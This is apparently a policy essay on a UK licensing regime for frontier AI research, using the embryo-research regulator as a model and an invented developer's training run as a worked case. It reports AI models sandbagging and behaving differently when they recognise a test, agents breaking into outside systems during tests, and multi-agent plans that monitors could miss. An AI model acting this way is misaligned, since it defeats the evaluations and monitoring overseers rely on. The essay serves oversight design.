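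The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline or recognises faces in the street. Responsibility now falls mostly on the users of AI systems, and the committee wants it to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), high-risk systems might need approval before release or deployment, and companies would have to check for human rights risks when designing, developing and using a system.

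These duties would apply in the laboratory, but they wouldn't give an official a say over an experiment that would harm people's rights only if it went wrong. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced his much harsher superintelligence bill six days before the report came out, which suggests he saw the two as serving different purposes.

The Joint Committee wants a single statutory body to oversee AI in every sector, with powers that include setting codes of practice and imposing sanctions (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The solicitors Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) add in *AI & Human Rights* that it could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. They doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Their objection has less force against a regulator of frontier research, which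 would deal with a few companies doing similar work, but it is a good reason not to have the same organisation regulate both frontier research and the use of AI in every sector.

Lord Holmes of Richmond first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill, in the House of Lords in 2023. It would create an AI Authority to check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Anyone training an AI model would have to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. This requirement would affect research at an early stage, but mainly to protect the owners of the data. The authority could not refuse permission for a training run.

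Some peers want broader AI regulation. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker asked whether ministers would consider regulation "at the point of development and not simply at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament.

A British regulator could also set broad principles, such as a duty to keep research under human control, and let each company decide how to comply. Principles last longer than technical rules, and officials can apply them to experiments that Parliament did not foresee. But they are a weak basis for refusing a licence, because a company can always argue that its method satisfies them. The HFEA largely avoids this problem because the 1990 Act contains precise prohibitions and the authority's code of practice fills in the detail.

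The three American bills would each set up a regulator in the US Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, because its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced, the act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They would not need anyone's approval to begin training.

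Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for releasing AI models. A developer could train a model, test it and use it internally for a year before needing a licence. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect give the Trump administration's current practice a legal basis.

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require set levels of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. One of the bill's sponsors, Sara Jacobs, said it would also bring civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate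 danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is quick for a new regulator, but several generations of models could appear in that time.

Another American bill shows how easily a law can fail to cover research. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it in response to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside a structured test and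 involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would apparently not cover it.

Lawmakers could also license the company instead of the project. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years, and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that the proposal is modeled on the regulation of national banks. A charter suits a business that does many similar things every day. Charters would help a regulator exclude irresponsible companies, but a responsible company can still propose a reckless experiment, and a review every ten years would not catch it.

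None of these proposals would require a company to get a licence for each large training run. The SAFE AI Act comes close, since a limit on inputs could prevent a run from starting. A British law on the HFEA model would be stricter than all of them at the planning stage, but the Commons committee's regulator would already have most of the powers needed after that.

### An illustrative application

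In this invented example, Larkfield, a developer in London, applies to train a general-purpose model with 2 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^26 operations. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, the run would last about 111 days.

Larkfield sends an enquiry form to the regulator and names a person responsible, as an embryo laboratory would. The form asks for the purpose of the research, and Larkfield writes that the model will help people with science, software and office work.

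The HFEA would ask whether the project was necessary or desirable for one of the eight purposes in the 1990 Act. A similar list would not help an AI regulator, because a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to its danger. If the list included scientific discovery, every general-purpose model would qualify, and a model good enough at chemistry to help find medicines may also help someone make a poison. The regulator could reject an application to build a model specifically for cyberattacks, but Larkfield's model may acquire the same skill while learning to write software.

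The next test is necessity. Kathy Niakan could show that she needed human embryos because mouse embryos lacked some of the gene products she wanted to study. Larkfield says that a smaller model wouldn't do because it aims to build a more capable one. That is true, but it would be equally true of any frontier model, so the test would not exclude any of them. The regulator would instead have to judge whether the expected benefits justified the risk, which the HFEA's committee can largely avoid doing because it has the necessity test.

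Quantities are easier to estimate in AI research than in embryo research. Niakan couldn't be sure how many of her thawed embryos would be usable, but Larkfield knows how much computation it will use to within a few per cent, and the regulator can check that figure against the number of chips.

The results are the hardest part. Developers can forecast one thing about a large model quite well, which is its average error in predicting text. The error tends to follow a curve of this form:

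error ≈ E + A × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and A and b are numbers that the developer estimates from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent. But the error is an average over every kind of text, so the developer can't tell from it whether the model will be able to break into a computer network, which may depend on a skill that hardly affects the average.

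Larkfield has therefore tested a smaller model, trained with a hundredth of the compute. It failed in all 50 attempts to break into a test network, which is still compatible with a true success rate as high as nearly 6 per cent. The result is only a rough guide to how the large model would perform.

Niakan couldn't predict her results either, but she could describe the worst that might happen in the laboratory. An edited embryo might develop abnormally, and it would die within days whatever she learned. Larkfield's experiment will produce a working tool, and its reviewers can't list everything the tool might do.

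Two outside experts review the application. One thinks the forecasts are too optimistic. The other points out that Larkfield's monitors watch each AI agent separately and might miss a plan divided among several agents. Larkfield changes its monitoring and splits the run into stages. Inspectors visit, find that too many employees can copy the weights, and return after the company has restricted access.

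The licensing committee then grants permission for the first 40 per cent of the computation. The licence expires at the end of that stage, because an HFEA-style three-year licence would outlast the model. Larkfield must test the model every two weeks on an isolated network, and must stop and report if the model succeeds in more than 5 of 50 break-in attempts. It needs further permission to release the model or use it for AI research.

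On day 38, with about a third of the computation done, the model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts, and Larkfield pauses the run. It tells the regulator that competitors already sell models with this skill, and that hospitals and banks need such models to find their own weaknesses. Both points may be true, but neither is evidence that Larkfield can control the model it will have on day 111. The committee must decide within days, using whatever limits ministers have set. It could end the run, or let it continue once Larkfield has strengthened its defences and lowered the level at which it must stop again.

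Once the run ended, the regulator would still have to decide what happens to the model. An embryo laboratory disposes of its embryos when its permission ends, but Larkfield would have a partly trained model that can break into networks, along with every copy saved since the first day. If the regulator ordered the company to delete them all, it would need a way to confirm that no copies remained. If it let the company keep them for safety research, they could still be stolen. The licence should settle this before training starts, when Larkfield still needs permission and has no valuable model to lose.

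## Inspection and keeping up with fast research

Larkfield told the regulator about its model's break-ins, as its licence required. A less scrupulous company might have kept quiet, leaving inspectors to find the break-ins themselves. The HFEA has inspected embryo laboratories since 1991, using methods that suit work done in one building at a pace limited by how fast cells divide.

### How the HFEA checks a laboratory

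The 1990 Act requires the HFEA to inspect licensed premises at least once every two years, however good a centre's record is. With 141 licensed establishments, that means about 70 visits a year. *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA's recommendations to the government, explains that inspectors rely on performance data, written policies and protocols, and their own observations. In a research laboratory, they can compare the dates in the log with the contents of the incubator.

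The result of an inspection can depend heavily on who the inspectors are. Lord Winston, a pioneer of IVF, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that inspectors had once called his laboratory the best they had ever visited. A year later a different group gave it a terrible review, although he had changed nothing that the first group praised. He blamed jealousy among inspectors who worked in private practice, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament (2026). This is only his account, and he had a stake in the dispute. But inconsistent inspection would be a bigger risk in AI, where inspectors have much less established practice to judge a laboratory against.

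Between visits, the HFEA depends on what centres report. It says incidents occurred in less than 1 per cent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25. But centres can't report incidents they don't know about. Clinics must report severe cases of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a dangerous reaction to fertility drugs, yet a patient who falls ill may go to a local hospital that doesn't share its records with the clinic.

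The HFEA also tries to anticipate new science. Since 2004 its staff have run an annual "horizon scan", in which they search journals, follow conferences and consult an international group of experts, then report to its Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee. According to a February 2024 HFEA paper for that committee, a topic within the HFEA's remit gets high priority if at least two of these are true: it is likely to arrive within three years, patients would want it, it is technically feasible, and it raises ethical issues or public interest. Staff proposed nine high-priority topics for 2024–25, including embryo models, eggs and sperm grown from other cells, and AI in fertility treatment.

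The HFEA can follow new research through journals and conferences because embryologists publish their results. Frontier AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so an AI regulator that relied on the same sources would learn about those methods long after the companies had started using them. It would need a legal right to see unpublished results.

The HFEA has gaps in its powers. They cover only licensed premises, so it could do nothing about Apricity, an online fertility service that arranged treatment in other companies' clinics and closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA also can't require manufacturers to reveal what is in the fluid embryos grow in. Winston said his colleagues had found 302 proteins in one such fluid that they hadn't known were there. An AI regulator would have similar gaps if it could inspect developers but not the firms that rent them chips or build their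 tests.

### What an AI inspector could observe

The HFEA has thought about inspecting AI because clinics use it to grade embryos. In a June 2022 discussion paper, *The regulation of scientific developments*, HFEA staff wrote that many regulators lacked the ability to understand AI. They expected inspection to change considerably if an inspector had to question a machine instead of an embryologist or a doctor.

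An inspector would learn less from visiting a data centre than from visiting an embryo laboratory. The inspector could count the chips and read the electricity meter to estimate how much computation the building could perform. But the same chips can train a new model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions, and these activities look much alike to a visitor. To tell them apart, the inspector would need the scheduling records, which list each job, the chips it used and how long it used them. If 100,000 chips drew full power all month and the records accounted for only 70,000 of them, the company would have to explain how it used the other 30,000.

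The chips may also be abroad, in a building owned by someone else, while the researchers work in London. A licence should therefore cover the training run wherever it takes place, and require the developer to get the same records from its supplier.

An inspector could learn more about danger from test results than from chip records, but test results are easier to misread. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A model might also "sandbag", or perform below its real ability, because someone has instructed it to or because of a flaw in its training. A poor score on a hacking test might therefore not mean that the model lacks the skill. More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic accepts that its methods for measuring how often models recognise tests are imperfect.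 An inspector could also compare a model's test results with logs of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to expect a test.

Developers already write some of the documents that an inspector would ask for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on how the company monitors internal use, protects model weights and reviews a model before its staff may use it. The report is 186 pages and covers six months at one company. Inspectors would need to check a sample of its statements against the original records, just as an inspector at a fertility clinic would open an incubator instead of relying on the log.

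### Incidents that companies found late

Several of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems came to light slowly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had happened in January.

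A law requiring companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it would not have shortened those seven months, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The law would also need to require developers to search their logs regularly. The fourth incident is also a good argument for outside review, since Anthropic came across it while preparing for such a review.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 85 working years, so a regulator would have to use AI to read logs too. It should use a different developer's model for at least part of the work, because a model trained to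 overlook some kinds of misbehaviour in itself may also overlook them in its successors.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside firm, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so inspecting Anthropic's premises might not have exposed the fault. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during AISI's own testing of an Anthropic model. A regulator that ran dangerous tests would therefore need somebody to inspect its test environment too.

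Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests to a model, had gone undetected for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An inspector who sent the classifier a few forbidden requests each week might have found the gap much sooner.

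### What outsiders can see today

AISI has no right to training records, internal logs or models that a company keeps for its own use, so it depends on what developers agree to show it. METR has no public authority, but its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

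METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much outsiders can learn from a company's private documents. In the section METR reviewed, which resembles a safety case, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

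Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public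 evidence suggested.

This reassurance will not last, because Anthropic is trying to remove the limits it depends on. The withheld examples also matter, because members of the public who read only the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of the previous report, agreeing with its conclusion but finding the evidence inadequate. A licensing committee that received such a review would have good reason to ask for more evidence before allowing a more capable model.

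METR looked further inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

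A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a licence, the regulator would decide whether a company had crossed such a threshold, as the HFEA would decide the age of an embryo if a laboratory disputed it.

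Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Security specialists disagree about how much this will achieve. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people with this access may find things that a much larger team without it would miss.

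The law could give inspectors this access at every developer, and no company could withdraw it. It could let inspectors see trade secrets on condition that they kept those secrets confidential. Manufacturers can already give Britain's medicines regulator details of their products that nobody else may see.

### Approval at the speed of automated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the most detailed figures so far on how much research AI agents do inside a frontier company. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

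Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If a company with 500 researchers worked at that rate and an average experiment took ten days of agent labour, it would run 285 experiments a day. The HFEA's committee meets every other month, and the HFEA considered one new project in 2025. At the company's rate, about 17,000 experiments would run between two meetings of a committee on that schedule.

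These figures don't show that research has sped up elevenfold. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise in success may come from changes in the tasks researchers hand over. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, though some who worked on the latest model had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

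METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a more modest estimate and probably a better guide to overall progress. METR compared the models' recent scores on a combined index of many tests with the trend between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR did not find that AI could yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

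So a regulator can't approve every experiment, but people still make the large decisions, and those are few enough for it to examine. That may change. In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. If Parliament passed a law in 2027, the new regulator might open at about the same time.

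Instead of approving each project, the regulator could license the organisation. It would examine a company's security, monitoring and managers, then let it run any experiments it liked within the law, so the number of experiments would hardly matter. The HFEA wants to move in this direction for its clinics, with risk-based inspections and licences that last as long as a clinic meets the standards. But as with Jayapal's proposed charters, the regulator could miss a reckless plan from a well-run company.

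Another option is to license a class of work. The HFEA does something like this for treatment. Once it has authorised a new process, any clinic whose licence covers that activity may use it. For the first two years, clinics must tell the HFEA that they are using the process and report data on the results, and the HFEA can withdraw the authorisation if the evidence is unfavourable. An AI regulator could cover both routine research and hazardous tests this way. It could authorise experiments that use models below a certain level of ability, run on isolated networks and keep a record of every run. The company would decide whether each experiment qualified, and inspectors would check a sample.

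Inspectors who checked experiments at random would need a large sample. If one experiment in 1,000 fell outside the authorised class and inspectors checked 300, they would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding any violation. They would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A more efficient method would be for software to check every record for warning signs, such as an outside internet address, and for inspectors to examine the suspicious ones.

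The regulator could also require individual approval only for training runs above a compute threshold. A frontier company starts few runs that large, so a committee could examine each one properly. But the threshold would go out of date sooner if research sped up. If research doubled in speed, developers might reduce the compute needed for a given capability as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. The small experiments that led to those reductions might never need approval themselves.

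These approaches work best together. Every frontier developer would hold an organisational licence, routine experiments would proceed under class licences, and the committee would reserve its time for very large runs and proposals to let agents direct research. Some delay in those cases might be welcome. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

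### How the 1990 Act has aged

A law can become outdated even when its regulator keeps up with the research. The parts of the 1990 Act that have lasted best describe a purpose without specifying a method. This is why the Act's general tests still worked for gene editing at the Francis Crick Institute, although CRISPR didn't exist as an editing tool when Parliament wrote them.

The law has been less flexible where it names techniques. Mitochondrial donation became lawful as a treatment only after Parliament approved regulations in 2015 that permit two methods. Scientists have studied a third, polar body transfer, which uses the genetic material in a tiny cell that an egg sheds as it matures. The HFEA could not license it for treatment even if it worked better than the other two, because the regulations don't mention it.

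Even so, the Act handled mitochondrial donation relatively well. When Parliament amended the Act in 2008, it gave ministers the power to permit such treatment later through regulations, so in 2015 they could permit it without a new Act. Where ministers have no such power, Parliament has to reopen the Act itself, which it has done only once, in 2008.

The HFEA began publicly discussing concrete reforms in 2020 and published fifteen proposals in November 2023. It wants to vary inspections according to risk, impose fines, and have more freedom to support new treatments and research. Changing the two-year inspection rule might not need an Act, since ministers can sometimes remove regulatory burdens by order. But the HFEA told peers in June 2026 that the way it regulates had not changed since 1990.

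At that debate, on 4 June, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee and a draft bill. Baroness Blake of Leeds replied for the government that the legislative programme was full and that ministers could not pursue reform in the current session. She said they would consider their options, including a committee. As of December 2026, three years after the HFEA made its proposals, they have not become law, and a government bill is unlikely before the next session.

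Nobody in that debate argued that the existing law was fully up to date. The delay came from a shortage of parliamentary time, and an AI Act would face the same shortage. The minister took 31 months to answer the HFEA's proposals, whereas OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks in seven months.

### Broad principles and regulatory sandboxes

The HFEA's preferred remedy is for Parliament to set principles and leave the choice of techniques to the regulator. Under such a law, the HFEA itself could approve or reject polar body transfer. An AI Act could likewise require that people remain able to understand and stop automated research, and let the regulator decide which supervision methods are currently good enough.

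The drawback is that officials would make some decisions that now belong to Parliament. A scientific committee can judge whether a third method of mitochondrial donation is safe, but some people object to the treatment on moral grounds. Letting AI systems direct the research that produces their successors also raises both safety and moral questions. The HFEA recognises the danger of appearing to write its own rules. It suggests public debate before important changes and regular reports to a select committee, although a select committee can only question and criticise a regulator's decisions.

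Regulations offer Parliament more control. Ministers could put the compute threshold and the list of dangerous abilities in a statutory instrument, which both Houses would have to approve, as they did for mitochondrial donation. MPs normally cannot amend an instrument and very rarely reject one. An Act can let an urgent instrument take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves it within a few weeks. That procedure would suit AI, provided the outright prohibitions stayed in the Act, where ministers could not loosen them so easily.

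The HFEA also wants to use regulatory sandboxes, like the one the Nuffield Council proposes for embryo models. The HFEA would let certain centres use a promising technique for a fixed period, require them to send in data, and then approve the technique more widely, extend the trial or end it. These trials are different from the isolated computer systems, also called sandboxes, in which engineers test AI models. Some regulatory sandboxes also protect a company from certain penalties if it reports specified incidents immediately. For AI, that protection could encourage companies to admit near misses. A regulator could also use a sandbox to try out a new way of supervising AI agents before requiring it everywhere.

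Sandboxes take a lot of work. According to the HFEA's paper, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, checks each proposal individually before accepting it and evaluates the results at the end. The HFEA also expected that approving more new techniques could expose more patients to some risk. It would exclude any technique with unacceptable safety risks, and a sandbox could not permit anything the law forbids.

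That exclusion would matter even more in AI. A clinic can limit a trial to 50 patients, but a company can't be sure of confining an agent that could break out of its test network. Sandboxes therefore suit only experiments whose failures would stay small, which rules out much of the work that makes people want a regulator.

Trials can also gradually weaken Parliament's control. By the time MPs consider a practice that began as a trial, companies may have spent heavily on it and customers may depend on it, making it much harder to vote to stop it. An AI Act could guard against this by setting an expiry date for every trial and requiring a vote in Parliament before the regulator could turn a trial of automated research into a general permission.

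## Who would sit on the regulator, pay for it and check it

Between votes in Parliament, a small group would decide which AI research could go ahead in Britain. At the HFEA, members of a fourteen-person board decide on new research projects, and the 1990 Act strictly limits who can join the board.

### Choosing the HFEA's board

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the 1990 Act, requires the chair and deputy chair to be lay members, which excludes anyone who has ever been a registered doctor, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped decide to fund research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other twelve members must be professionals, meaning people with one of those backgrounds. Five of these twelve are professionals, the most the law permits, so lay members outnumber professionals by nine to five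 overall.

A "lay" member here can be a professor of medical law or someone who earns a living advising fertility clinics, provided they are not a doctor and have never worked with embryos or funded research on them. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the storage and use of human tissue, has a stricter rule. Under *Schedule 2 The human tissue authority*, at least half its members must never have had a professional interest in anything it regulates.

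HFEA members serve terms of up to three years, and normally no more than two terms. The health secretary can remove a member for missing meetings for six months or being unfit for the job, but not for making an unwelcome decision. But ministers decide whether to reappoint members, so one who wants a second term has some reason to keep them happy. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Chair of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), a recruitment pack for the next chair, offers £47,360 a year for two to three days a week. The duties it lists include making sure that the HFEA meets the government's "policies and priorities for the sector".

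The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) require members to declare their interests at every meeting, and the HFEA publishes a register of those interests. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025), three of the twelve members present declared consultancy or advisory work in the fertility sector. The law allows such work, but a member with an interest in a particular licence normally can't take part in decisions about it, and a decision has no effect if they do.

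### Who checks the HFEA

The board usually meets at least six times a year, in public, and puts its papers and video recordings online. It can begin a meeting with a private session on legal or commercially sensitive matters. An AI regulator would probably spend much longer in private, because so much of its business would involve trade secrets and security flaws. It would have to make up for this by publishing fuller reasons for its decisions afterwards.

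The HFEA is legally separate from the Department of Health and Social Care, but its managers meet the department's officials every quarter and hold a formal accountability meeting once a year, according to the HFEA's *Authority minutes* (2026). The chief executive answers to Parliament for the HFEA's use of public money. The National Audit Office audits the accounts, and the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate the HFEA's conduct. Board members cannot sit in the House of Commons.

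Two panels hear appeals against the HFEA's licensing decisions, and each has seven independent members who don't sit on the HFEA's board. Appeals that reach court are expensive for a small regulator. An official review in 2023 noted that legal challenges kept putting pressure on the HFEA's budget. An AI regulator would face companies that could spend more on a single case than the HFEA spends in a year, so it would need money set aside for litigation.

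It would also need a different minister. The health secretary has little stake in whether a particular embryo laboratory is licensed, whereas the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for attracting AI investment. A Commons committee could have a veto over the chair's appointment, as the Treasury Committee already has for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Limiting members to a single term of five or six years would also leave them with less to gain from pleasing a minister.

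### IVF patients pay for research regulation

The HFEA had an operating income of £6.8 million in 2025–26, slightly less than the year before, and 88 staff. About 85 per cent of its funding came from fees and bank interest and 15 per cent from a government grant. The grant usually provides about 5 per cent, but it was larger that year because most of it paid for new computer systems.

Almost all the HFEA's fee income comes from a charge on each cycle of treatment. In November 2025 the board agreed to seek to raise the IVF charge by a fifth, to £120, which needed approval from the department and the Treasury. Research laboratories pay very little. They made five applications in 2025, which at no more than £750 each would have brought in at most £3,750. Fertility patients, and the health service when it pays for treatment, therefore cover nearly all the cost of regulating embryo research. A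 regulator that dealt only with AI research would have no treatment charges to subsidise it.

The HFEA's income from treatment charges rises and falls with the number of treatments. At the end of October 2025 it was forecasting a deficit of £411,000 for the year, £286,000 of it from a shortfall in income, and was leaving some jobs temporarily vacant to save money. Charging for each AI training run would be worse, because the regulator would lose the fee whenever it refused a run.

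### The 2023 review

The government last reviewed the HFEA as an organisation in 2023. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), led by Roland Green, examined whether the HFEA should exist and, if so, in what form. To justify its separation from government, a public body must pass at least one of three tests: it does technical work, it needs political impartiality, or it needs independence to establish facts. The review found that the HFEA passed all three.

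The review considered merging the HFEA with any of three larger or neighbouring regulators and rejected all three options. The most serious candidate was the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England and then had more than 3,000 employees to the HFEA's 76 or so. The review accepted that a merger might bring some benefits, such as more flexible use of staff and a power to fine clinics. But it warned that specialist knowledge could be lost, and none of the people interviewed wanted the change. The same reasoning supports a separate regulator for frontier AI research, since a small team inside a large inspectorate could easily lose its staff to more routine work.

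Most of the nineteen recommendations were practical. The HFEA was to plan a review of its fees within eighteen months, but this took longer than intended, and the fee review is still in its business plan for 2026–27. The department was to revive annual accountability meetings with a minister and prepare for staff changes in the small team that oversees the HFEA, which relied heavily on a few people's knowledge. Similar reliance would be a risk in AI, because a department with only two or three officials who understand frontier research would struggle to tell whether its regulator was doing a good job.

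The review's favourable verdict is weak evidence of whether the HFEA has drifted towards the interests of researchers and clinics. At the outset, the review judged governance to be good and did not focus on it. It engaged eighteen stakeholders, who represented patients, doctors, nurses and providers, and held no public consultation.

### The complaint about who is missing

David Jones, the bioethicist who objected that the HFEA never finally refused a research licence, thought its membership was part of the reason. In his commentary for the Progress Educational Trust, he recalled the Warnock committee's advice that the public would trust a regulator only if its membership was wide-ranging. He accused the HFEA of systematically excluding people who wanted stricter protection for embryos, and said that the MP Evan Harris had acknowledged this. Jones thought that, as a result, the HFEA encouraged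 new developments as far as it could while placating the public, and ran consultations that favoured its own plans. He wanted a national bioethics committee with inclusive membership to advise on new developments without making policy.

Part of the complaint has a good answer, because Parliament has decided that some embryo research is lawful and the HFEA's job is to apply that decision. A member who believed all such research was wrong would have to either reject applications that met the legal tests or act against their conscience. If enough members refused lawful projects on principle, applicants would win on appeal. The argument over whether to allow embryo research at all belongs in Parliament, or in an inquiry like Warnock's.

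But this answer covers only people who could never grant a licence. Someone who thinks the 1990 Act is too permissive can still apply it honestly, and might be especially good at asking whether a project really needs human embryos. Excluding everyone with strict views would remove the members most likely to notice a weak justification. Graham James, a retired Church of England bishop, now chairs the Licence Committee, so a religious background doesn't bar someone from the board, though his position doesn't show how strictly he or his colleagues read the Act.

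An AI regulator would face this dispute from two sides. Some candidates would want to stop all frontier research, and others would regard any refusal as an attack on progress. Neither group could do the job, so ministers could ask each candidate to describe one application they would grant and one they would refuse. A researcher who left a company because it took too many risks could probably describe both, and should be eligible.

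### Experts without a stake in the result

HFEA members who have an interest in a case declare it and leave the room. This works fairly well because the HFEA licenses more than a hundred establishments, so a member who advises one clinic can still judge the others. There are only four or five frontier AI developers, so a member who worked for one would have an interest in every case, because refusing a rival's training run would help their employer. Current employees, paid advisers and shareholders of these companies should therefore not sit on the board.

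If the law followed the HFEA's definition of a lay member and excluded only people who had built or funded AI models, a lobbyist for an AI company might qualify. The Human Tissue Authority's definition would be safer because it excludes anyone who has ever had a professional interest in the field.

The regulator would still need members who understand the work. Universities are one source, though some academics depend on companies for grants or computing power. Others could come from AISI, or from banks and telecoms firms that have to defend their networks against AI agents. People from nuclear or aviation safety know how to question a safety case, even if they have never trained a model. Former employees of the developers have the most relevant knowledge, and could join after selling their shares and waiting a year or two.

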